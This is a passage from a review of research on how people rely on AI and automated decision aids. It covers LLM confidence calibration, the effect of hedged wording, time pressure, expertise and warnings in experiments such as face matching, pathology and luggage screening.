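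Chatbots usually don't indicate how confident they are, so users judge from the text how likely an answer is to be correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgements with confidence scores taken from inside the models. For multiple-choice questions, the score was the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter, divided by the total for all four letters. For short-answer trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "true".

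The 301 participants, all in the United States, each judged the chance that the model was right on 40 questions. In the first experiment, 122 of them read ordinary explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. The researchers scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the same measure as Li and Steyvers, on which 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people's judgments scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors, but little of it reached readers.

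People also thought the multiple-choice answers more accurate than they were. To measure such gaps, the researchers sorted answers into bands by stated confidence. If band m contains nₘ of the N answers, with average confidence confₘ and a share accₘ of right answers, the expected calibration error is

Σ (nₘ/N) × |confₘ − accₘ|.

For people who judged GPT-3.5, this came to about 0.29, or 29 percentage points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. The researchers picked questions to cover low and high model confidence about equally, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to a more accurate chatbot would have expected more correct answers. But the choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

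In a second experiment with 179 people, long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were most confident after the long explanations and least confident after answers without an explanation, but they told right answers from wrong ones no better with the long explanations (0.54) than without any (0.57).

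Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why explanations sound surer than the models' internal scores justify. Developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. A model may also generate whatever text best fits the answer it has already produced. The experiments did not test either idea.

The same experiment varied the wording of the explanations. People were least confident when the explanation began "I am not sure", more confident with "somewhat sure" and most confident with "sure", so they at least understood the order of the phrases. The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording reflected its internal confidence score by keeping only the judgements in which the two happened to match. In these judgements, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

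However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. They chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

Developers could use a model's internal scores to choose the wording, but they would have to pick the right score. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) warns that a model's probability of generating a particular text may not be what users mean by certainty. If a model is equally likely to write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris", each version has a probability of only a third, even though all three give the same answer.

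It's also unsafe to rely on a chatbot's own account of how confident it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and found that the ratings had more to do with a model's commitment to its answer than with whether the answer was right. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) compared models using hedged sentences whose confidence people had rated, and found that most models are also unreliable at expressing their confidence in words.

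### Hedges and their effect on users

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer to a trivia question that began with a given phrase:

| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
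| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase was judged only about 25 times. Chance could therefore explain much of the difference between neighbouring phrases, but not the difference between 4% and 96%.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people rely on answers that express neither confidence nor doubt even more than on emphatic ones, and that models rarely express either unless prompted. A user who sees only occasional hedges may therefore assume that the model is sure of everything else, much as a reader can assume that a recommendation without a warning has been checked.

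Rathi and colleagues prompted three models to include a phrase of certainty or doubt in answers to almost 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages. By their count, about 15% of the strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three, were wrong. GPT-4o's phrasing also followed how speakers of each language usually express certainty and doubt. It used a weak phrase such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers, compared with about 4% of its English ones.

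That did not protect Japanese readers. The researchers showed bilingual people hard geography questions, each with the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on that answer or look it up. They were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. This is reasonable if hedging is normal in Japanese, because a phrase that appears in most answers gives little information about any one of them. Developers therefore cannot assume that translated hedges will have the same effect.

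Kim and colleagues studied what people do when they can check an AI's answers. In 2023, 404 people in the United States each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For some groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

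| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine points, although people still did no better than those without the AI. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could have been due to chance. The evidence is mixed for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the exact wording matters. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, an impersonal hedge lowered agreement with the answer it was attached to by 14 points and a first-person hedge by only 6. The clearest difference was that people were less willing to use the system again after first-person hedges.

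The researchers attached the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. People in the first-person group were correct on about 76% of questions with a hedged answer and 74% of those with an unhedged one, compared with 64% in the group that saw no hedges. The hedges therefore seem to have worked mainly by making people more cautious about the whole system. More caution was bound to help because this AI was wrong half the time, but it could do harm with a more accurate one.

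In an additional analysis, an impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, adding the hedge improves expected accuracy only when an answer has more than about a 43% chance of being wrong. First-person hedges lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when it was wrong, so their break-even point is about 26%. These figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a chatbot that hedged every answer would make its users less accurate if most of its answers were right.

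Hedges can also fail to reduce trust. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI hedged, most thought it had trouble answering the question, but a few thought the hedge was meant to make the system seem more human or to avoid blame. Someone who sees hedges that way has no reason to check a hedged answer more carefully than an unhedged one.

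Highlighting doubtful words is more precise because it can point to the one date or dose in a long answer that needs checking. Kim and colleagues describe earlier experiments with highlights in computer code and search results as promising, particularly when the scores behind them are well calibrated. But the highlights that Bo, Wan and Anderson tested mostly just made people more cautious. Highlights based on the probability of each word may also mark an unusual phrase and miss a false date that the model generated with high probability.

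### Words or numbers

People mostly prefer to express uncertainty in words, because words feel natural and don't suggest more precision than the speaker has. Kim and colleagues also note that even experts misread numbers. Fregosi and colleagues used verbal labels in their puzzle study partly because one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. But that disagreement is a better argument against verbal labels, since a person who sees only the word cannot know what the developer meant by it.

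Percentages are more useful than words for deciding whether to follow advice, because a person can compare them with her own accuracy. Anyone with a record of past cases can also check them. If advice marked "90%" was right only 70% of the time, the developer overstated its accuracy, whereas "fairly sure" is too vague to be proved wrong. An aid with tested confidence scores should therefore show the percentage, with a word beside it for readers who prefer one. An exact percentage from a chatbot without tested scores would be misleading. A hedge makes a weaker claim, but it is still useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

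The claim that words are quicker to use remains largely untested. Budescu, Steyvers, Kim and their colleagues mention no time limit in the experiments described here. Kim's participants spent about two minutes on each question, and some used that time to act on the hedges. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet on 34% of questions with a hedged answer and 23% of the others. Impersonal hedges added about 23 seconds to the time spent on a question. Someone without time to search would have had to accept the hedged answer or guess.

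## What time pressure changes

A person in a hurry sees less of the evidence and has less time to check the aid's advice, so her own answers get worse. She should then follow the aid more often under the follow-or-reject rule. A rise in agreement under time pressure is therefore evidence of automation bias only if hurried people follow more wrong advice than the rule allows.

### How haste changes the best response

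Take the operator who is right 80% of the time alone, and suppose that haste cuts her unaided accuracy to 55%. The table shows how often the advice is right when she disagrees with it:

| Advice right with probability | With enough time (h = 0.8) | In a hurry (h = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 88% |

When she is in a hurry, she should follow the aid at both levels instead of only at 90%. If the two levels are equally common, she will be right in 75% of cases, compared with 85% when she had time. This is a drop of 10 percentage points, whereas without the aid her accuracy would have dropped by 25.

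However, she will appear much more biased. Suppose that 25 of 100 recommendations are wrong, five of them at 90% and 20 at 60%. With enough time, she goes along with nine of the 25, including all five at 90% and four at 60% on which she makes the same mistake herself. In a hurry, she accepts all 25. The number of right answers she gives up for wrong advice rises from four to about 14. An experimenter who measured either number would blame automation bias, although she followed the best policy both times.

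Haste also makes checking less worthwhile. The one-minute check in the earlier example caught half of all errors and was worth doing when the chance of an error was above 20%. If a queue is waiting and a minute now is worth two minutes later, that threshold doubles to 40%. If a rushed check also catches only a quarter of errors, the threshold doubles again to 80%, and even advice marked 60% is no longer worth checking.

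All this assumes that the person knows how much haste has reduced her accuracy. Someone who feels rushed but is as accurate as ever has no reason to defer more, and someone who doesn't notice that her accuracy has dropped will defer too little.

### Faces seen for two seconds

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested 129 people in the United States on a task that passport officers do every day, judging whether two photographs show the same person. Each participant saw 78 pairs online, in three blocks of 26. The faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, depending on the block, but there was no time limit for answering. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final one. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right on 92.3% of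 pairs.

In the table, the figures for first answers follow from the averages that the researchers report.

| Time to see the faces | First answer right | Final answer right | Gain | Pairs on which people changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points | 14.8% |

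The system helped most when people had the least time. Cutting the time from ten seconds to two lowered accuracy by 4.8 points in first answers but only 2.2 points in final ones.

People also changed their answers more often under pressure, which Hua and colleagues describe as greater reliance. But they point out that hurried people had more opportunity to change, because more of their first answers were wrong and so conflicted with the system's. If people and the system erred independently, they disagreed on about 35% of pairs at ten seconds and 39% at two, and people gave way in about 42% and 45% of those disagreements, respectively. On that assumption, more than half of the increase in changed answers came from having more disagreements.

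By the rule, people should have deferred to the system almost every time. Copying it would have made them right on 92.3% of pairs in every block, whereas they were right only 74% of the time even when they said they were "definitely" sure of their first answer. They deferred in about a quarter of disagreements when they were that sure, and in roughly seven in ten when they were guessing. Time pressure moved them slightly closer to the best policy, but they still deferred far too rarely.

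The results are less clear for the pairs the system got wrong. Final answers on those pairs were less accurate than first answers in every block, because people gave up right answers for the system's wrong ones. The relative drop in accuracy was 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. Hua and colleagues had predicted a larger drop under pressure, but the difference between the blocks was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors in each block, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also put the errors on pairs that a real algorithm had scored close to the borderline. People's first answers on those pairs seem to have been right less than half the time, so many of the right answers they gave up may have been lucky guesses.

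An earlier experiment by the same team, using different faces, produced the same pattern, but the effects were not significant despite a large sample. The researchers suspect that the faces were too easy. That would fit the rule that rushing people makes advice more valuable only when the rushing makes them noticeably less accurate. If so, the effect of two-second viewing on harder faces may not occur with easier ones.

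This experiment provides little evidence about automation bias in the strict sense, where people let a system's answer replace their own check. The faces had vanished before anyone saw the advice, so participants could only weigh their memory of two faces against a system they knew to be good. A passport officer can look again. People without a time limit usually take five or six seconds to compare a pair of faces, so only the two-second block put participants under much time pressure.

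### Pathologists against the clock

Rosbach and colleagues kept the evidence on the screen while 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone and then, two weeks later, with an aid that displayed its own estimate. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images.

Working alone, the experts missed the true figure by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the aid, they missed by 11.7 and 12.2. The aid may have reduced the effect of time pressure, as it did with faces, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

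Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but no more frequent. They counted a negative consultation whenever an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing, and her second estimate followed the aid to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The errors averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

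The evidence for greater severity is weak. The gap is about 8 points, but with only 19 cases on each side and errors that varied widely, its margin of error is roughly 13 points either way. The researchers give these figures only as a description and did not test the difference.

The count of negative consultations may also include changes that the aid didn't cause. An expert who puts an image at 24% one day might put it at 27% two weeks later without any advice. If that moved the expert to the wrong side of the 25% threshold, and the aid's estimate was also on that side, the researchers would count the change as automation bias. A group that made both estimates without the aid would have shown how often this happens. With the aid, 38 judgments about the threshold changed from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right, even though the aid reduced the average error.

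The best evidence that haste increased reliance comes from a variant of the weight of advice. With I again the first estimate, A the aid's and F the final one, it is

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

The measure runs from 0, for someone who ignores the aid, to 1, for someone who copies it. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. However, the measure also counts movement away from the advice. Someone who first says 40%, sees the aid's 60% and then says 30% scores 0.25. If hurried estimates are more erratic, the score can rise without any extra deference. In a statistical model that accounts for direction, the aid's weight was also higher under time pressure (0.48 against 0.41), so erratic estimates are probably not the whole explanation.

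Even a real increase could be the right response. For numerical estimates, the counterpart of the follow-or-reject rule is a weighted average. If the person's errors and the aid's are independent and do not lean in one direction, the best weight for the advice is

σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₐ²),

where σₚ and σₐ are the typical sizes of the person's errors and the aid's. Suppose the aid's errors were as large as those of an unhurried expert, so that the best weight was 0.5. Haste made the experts' own errors about 13% larger, which raises the best weight to 0.56. The observed shift of 0.06 is what an ideal estimator would have made on these assumptions. How large the aid's errors really were matters here, because a worse aid would deserve less weight at either speed.

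### How good the aid is and how hard the task is

Some earlier experiments found that haste improved people's use of an aid. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task and varied the time available and the aid's reliability. People depended on the aid more when hurried. This helped them when the aid was highly reliable, but their performance suffered when they were hurried and the aid was unreliable.

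Automation bias could explain the result for the unreliable aid, but so could haste itself, which makes people less accurate whether or not they have an aid. To show that extra reliance on the aid lowered accuracy, a researcher would have to compare people using it under time pressure with equally hurried people who have no aid.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which time pressure had an especially clear benefit. People who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under pressure, they complied with it and did as well as the aid or better. The participants in the face-matching experiment also trusted a good system too little, so haste can plausibly correct this by leaving people no time to question the advice.

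The later paper varied how hard the targets were to find and concluded that time pressure brings less benefit when they are easy. This follows from the rule, because a hurried person who can still spot an easy target may be as accurate as the aid and so gain nothing by copying it.

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found no extra reliance on an automated aid under time pressure. In the experiment, 45 novices looked at X-ray images of bags and judged whether each contained a gun or a knife. One group had five seconds per bag and the other had ten. For half of the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time showed before the search whether it had detected a threat.

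People with ten seconds were right on 90.4% of bags, compared with 83.7% for those with five. The aid slightly lowered accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%, and this loss did not differ significantly between the two groups. Rieger and colleagues suggest that their time limit was milder than in the earlier experiments, where people may have had to rely on the aid. They also note that their participants were more accurate than the aid on their own, so they had good reason not to rely on it.

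That reason is weaker for the hurried group. If the aid lowered both groups' accuracy by about the same two points, hurried people were right about 85% of the time without it, which was also the aid's accuracy. By the rule, it then makes no difference whether they follow the aid, unless they know which of its answers to trust.

In each block of 60 bags, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so its "threat" messages were right 78% of the time (29 of 37) and its "no threat" messages 96% of the time (22 of 23). A hurried person who was right on 85% of both kinds of bag would do best to accept "no threat" and make up her own mind about "threat", which would make her right on about 89%. But participants could hardly have worked this out, because the researchers told them only that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and gave them just an overall score after each block.

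The experiment also recorded how much of each bag people examined, by making them uncover the image piece by piece with the mouse. Most studies lack such direct evidence of checking. People uncovered more of a bag when it held no weapon, because they could stop as soon as they found one. This difference was 22 percentage points without the aid and 18 with it, and 17 points in the hurried group compared with 23 in the other. So haste and the aid each cut searches short on harmless bags. If hurried people were letting the aid search for them, haste should have increased the aid's effect, but it did not do so significantly. With 45 participants, the researchers could have missed a modest increase.

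Hurried people also missed more weapons. Their accuracy was 9.4 points lower than the other group's on bags with a weapon and 4.0 points lower on bags without one. Some of the extra misses may be due to the scoring, since the researchers told participants that a late answer would count as "no threat".

### Advice before or after looking

When the advice arrives may matter as much as the time limit. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) also showed participants X-ray images of luggage, for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Participants worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the advice came before people inspected the bag, and the shorter time limit lowered performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit lowered performance only for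 people working alone.

Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, contrary to Rice and Keller's finding. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the damage from time pressure, but only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment.

Later papers disagree about what this research implies for reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey as evidence that people rely less on aids when time is short. Hua and colleagues describe a study of a medical search task in which people with an aid searched X-rays less under time pressure, and interpret this as more reliance. The confusion arises partly because Rieger and Manzey also wrote *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, which is about simulated medical images. The published summary of the luggage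 study supports neither reading, because it reports how well people performed, and people can perform equally well while relying on an aid to very different degrees.

The face-matching results agree with the second luggage experiment. In both, people looked before seeing the advice, and haste did little harm to their final answers. One possible reason is that someone who has already looked knows whether she got a good view and can defer to the aid if she did not. Someone who sees the advice first may use it to interpret an unclear image, leaving her with no independent opinion to compare with the aid's.

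*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared the two orders directly. Participants played doctors choosing a medicine for each of a series of sick aliens by applying rules to the alien's symptoms. Some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation at once, some saw them only after answering themselves, some had no AI, and some had a random mix. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without time pressure. Those under pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another that prompted them to finish each case.

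Under time pressure, people answered faster and accepted more wrong advice when the recommendation came first than in the other conditions. The researchers did not see this difference without time pressure. This is the clearest evidence that haste increases over-reliance, but it applies only when the recommendation comes first. It does not show that people relied too much by the rule, because each faster answer left time for another patient.

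A smaller experiment with 159 people switched time pressure on and off every five minutes. People changed their behaviour when the pressure first began and kept the new behaviour after it stopped. This is a problem for the face-matching and pathology experiments, which tested the same people with and without pressure. If participants carried hurried habits into the unhurried part, those experiments may have underestimated the effect of time pressure.

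Swaroop and colleagues found that people who accepted a lot of wrong advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. Among those who saw a mix of formats, only the people who over-relied less were more accurate than both the AI alone and people working without it. When average reliance rises under time pressure, some people may therefore be deferring far too much while others barely respond to the pressure.

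The timing of the pressure may matter too. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before they saw the AI's recommendation. Time pressure sometimes raised reliance and sometimes lowered it, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began. This makes sense if pressure during the first look weakens a person's own answer, while pressure after the advice arrives leaves less time to reconsider it.

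### Time that people can spend elsewhere

The luggage experiments set a time limit for each bag, so a participant who accepted the advice at once could not carry the saved seconds over to a harder bag. In real work, time pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a countdown, as Rosbach and colleagues point out for pathology. Hua and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with one time limit for the whole task.

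An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a person takes 10 seconds to accept advice that is right 75% of the time, or 25 seconds to work out an answer that is right 80% of the time. If she has 25 seconds for each of 48 cases, she should work them all out and get about 38 right instead of 36. But if she has 20 minutes and an endless queue, the comparison changes:

| Policy for 20 minutes | Cases finished | Right | Wrong |
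|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| Work out each answer | 48 | 38 | 10 |

Accepting the advice is then better unless a wrong decision does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a right one does good. A doctor's wrong decisions often do that much harm, but mistakes in sorting routine messages may not. Swaroop and colleagues asked people to treat as many aliens as possible and to treat them correctly, so it could have been sensible to work faster even if that meant accepting more wrong advice.

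A second task has the same effect as a queue, because people can use the time they save on one task for the other. An experimenter who scores only the aided task may therefore mistake a reasonable division of attention for complacency, and will miss gains on the other task, such as the better tracking by Wickens and Colcombe's pilots.

Hurry can also last for hours. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, had 40 experienced freelance programmers build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded every step, then used a language model to estimate how many steps an average programmer would have needed without AI. If a person took n steps with AI and would have needed m without it, the offloading score is

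(m − n) / m.

Someone who takes 120 steps for work that would otherwise need 200 has a score of 0.4. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group. In the interactions the researchers classified, programmers with one hour reused the AI's output directly 25.6% of the time, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours. They also rejected it less often, 15.6% of the time compared with 22.8%.

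This is weaker evidence about haste than it appears. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that time pressure increases reliance and used the difference between the groups to show that their new measure works. Simpler measures, such as the share of the final code that came from AI, did not differ significantly between the groups. Programmers in both groups also rated their mental workload almost the same, so those with one hour may not have felt much more hurried. Still, one would expect people who are short of time to copy more. The score does not measure how many of the AI's mistakes the programmers let through, so it cannot show whether they copied too much.

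### Haste and confidence signals together

None of these experiments varied time pressure and the aid's stated confidence independently. Most of the experiments on confidence signals kept the time fixed. The uninhabited-vehicle operators, for example, always had 25 seconds. Comparing a fast experiment with a slow one can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the tasks and aids also differ.

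In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues use the aid's confidence to decide how much time a person should get for each case. They treat the aid's answer as an anchor that people need time to move away from. In one of their studies, on predicting students' performance, people with less time adjusted less. They argue that if the total time is fixed, people should spend as much of it as possible on cases where the aid's confidence is low and as little as possible where it is high. They prove that this division is the best one under an assumption about how accurate people and the aid are together. They also compare it with giving every case the same time and with assigning long and short times at random.

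Suppose half of the advice is right 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. A person working alone is right 80% of the time if she has 40 seconds, 70% if she has 25 and 55% if she has 10. She follows the aid whenever it is more accurate than she is. With an average of 25 seconds per case, the three policies give these results:

| Policy | Right on 90% advice | Right on 60% advice | Right overall |
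|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds for every case | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 10 or 40 seconds at random | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 10 seconds at 90%, 40 seconds at 60% | 90% | 80% | 85% |

The gain comes entirely from the low-confidence cases, where a person can contribute if given enough time. If those cases are also hard for people, the extra time may be wasted. In the income-prediction task, for instance, the AI was more accurate than people at every level of confidence. The policy also depends on a confidence score that distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice. If the AI were overconfident, people would rush through the errors that most needed their attention.

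A hurried person might rely on a warning label more than usual, because she can read "low confidence" much faster than she can examine the evidence, or she might overlook it. The experiments on graded alerts don't settle which is more likely, because they disagreed about whether a demanding second task makes such alerts more or less helpful. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, asked whether making an aid more transparent reduces the harm that time pressure does to people's use of it, again with uninhabited vehicles. But their experiment does not test confidence signals, because a display of reasons takes much longer to read than a short label.

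The follow-or-reject rule makes a precise, testable prediction. If haste cuts a person's unaided accuracy from 80% to 55%, she should start following advice marked 60% and keep following advice marked 90%. If haste cuts it only to 70%, she should still reject advice marked 60% whenever she disagrees with it. If she starts accepting that advice anyway, she follows more wrong advice than she would under the rule. To detect this, researchers would have to measure people's unaided accuracy at each time limit and each level of confidence, as well as how often they agree with the aid.

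## Experience and training

To use an aid well, a person must know how accurate their own judgment is, where the aid tends to fail, and what its confidence signal means. Training can improve each kind of knowledge, but a course that improves one may leave the others unchanged.

| Kind of training | What it should change | Error it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the task | Her unaided accuracy | Missed problems and acceptance of wrong advice |
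| Knowledge of how the aid fails | Where she expects errors | Acceptance of wrong advice on those cases |
| Practice with the aid's errors | Whether she checks | Wrong actions that follow a skipped check |
| Understanding of probabilities | How she reads a confidence signal | Rejection of right advice that sounds unsure |

Skill helps because a person can improve on the aid only where she is more accurate than it is. In the earlier example, an operator who was right 55% of the time alone could reach 75% with the aid, and one who was right 80% of the time alone could reach 85%.

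Knowing how an aid fails is more useful than knowing how often it fails. Suppose an aid is right on 900 of 1,000 images, including only 50 of the 100 blurred ones, and its user is right 80% of the time on both clear and blurred images. If she knows only that the aid is wrong 10% of the time, she should accept all its advice, and she will get 900 right. If she also knows how poorly it does on blurred images, she can use her own judgement on those and get 930 right.

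A lesson on probabilities addresses the opposite error, which is rejecting all flagged advice. In the earlier example, doing so more than doubled the number of mistakes. People who have learned only to look for the aid's faults might be especially prone to this error.

### Novices and experts

Experts are better equipped to resist wrong advice, but they still follow it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists. According to the trade report *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), the AI's suggestions influenced all three groups.

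The very experienced radiologists were 82.3% accurate when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% accurate when it was wrong. Part of that gap may exist because right suggestions raised their accuracy. The researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out. If the very experienced ones would have been 70% accurate on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 12 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 25.

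Skill also helps an expert little if they do not look carefully. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on another study, describes radiologists whose median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. They also looked at those cases less. This suggests that the AI's answer replaced part of their search, although a faint tumour that the AI missed may also be hard for a person to see. Experience did not fully protect the pathologists who worked under time pressure either.

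Comparisons between novices and experts can mislead if researchers count only negative consultations, because experts have more right answers to lose. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time before seeing any advice and gives up one right answer in ten when the advice is wrong. A novice is right 40% of the time and gives up one in five. Both lose a right answer in 8% of the cases with wrong advice, although the novice is twice as likely to give up a right answer. To compare the two fairly, researchers need the answers each gave before seeing the advice.

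### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They had five practice trials with feedback and no time limit, then ten trials with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In most of the timed trials, they answered, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

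The main results come from the five easier trials, in which participants could see everything they needed to identify the aircraft.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, unadjusted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice score and views and knowledge of AI | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Right in practice | 52% | 77% |

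On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted figures have 95% confidence intervals of 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The adjusted figures are about twice as high as the unadjusted ones, probably because they cover only trials with wrong advice. The unadjusted figures are shares of 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public, about as many as expected if they included every easier trial with AI advice, right or wrong.

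That also casts doubt on the finding that cadets and the public rejected right advice equally often. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals are far too large for that. Cadets probably received right advice in about 258 of the 516 trials, and the researchers counted 229 of those as rejections. Since cadets were right 77% of the time in practice, most of the 229 were probably trials in which the cadet already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

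The difference in following wrong advice is large, but the comparison cannot show that training caused it. West Point selects its students, so the cadets may have differed from the public before their training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because the task requires no knowledge of technology. But familiarity with AI could change how readily people accept its advice, even if it does not help them recognise a wing. The cadets also took part for course credit, and may have tried harder.

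Skill at the task may be the most important difference between the cadets and the public. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by following advice, but a cadet who is right 77% of the time has good reason to keep her answer. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the practice score, but five trials measure skill too crudely for the adjustment to remove its whole effect. However, the cadets probably had more correct first answers that wrong advice could change, so the raw rates may understate how much better they resisted it.

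If education about AI explained the gap, people who knew more about AI should follow wrong advice less often. In the adjusted analysis, knowledge of and experience with AI made no measurable difference. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the analysis looked for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve. In the full public survey of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn had found a curve like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident.

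The experiment also varied the description of the advice's source, which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing them. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with the confident description and 4.6% with the cautious one, while the public changed theirs at almost the same rate with both. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but this could not improve their accuracy, because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Everyone worked under time pressure, so the experiment doesn't show whether the cadets' advantage depends on it.

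### Warnings before use

Warning people takes far less time than giving them a military education, and researchers can assign warnings at random. Vicente and Matute (2026) did this in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue as healthy or diseased, depending on whether the tissue had more dark or light cells. An AI advised them on 60 images and was wrong on ten, always those with the same 60:40 split of colours. The researchers then showed them 25 more images without the AI's advice.

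In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither statement. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Information | With the AI on | After it was switched off |
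|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | Warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
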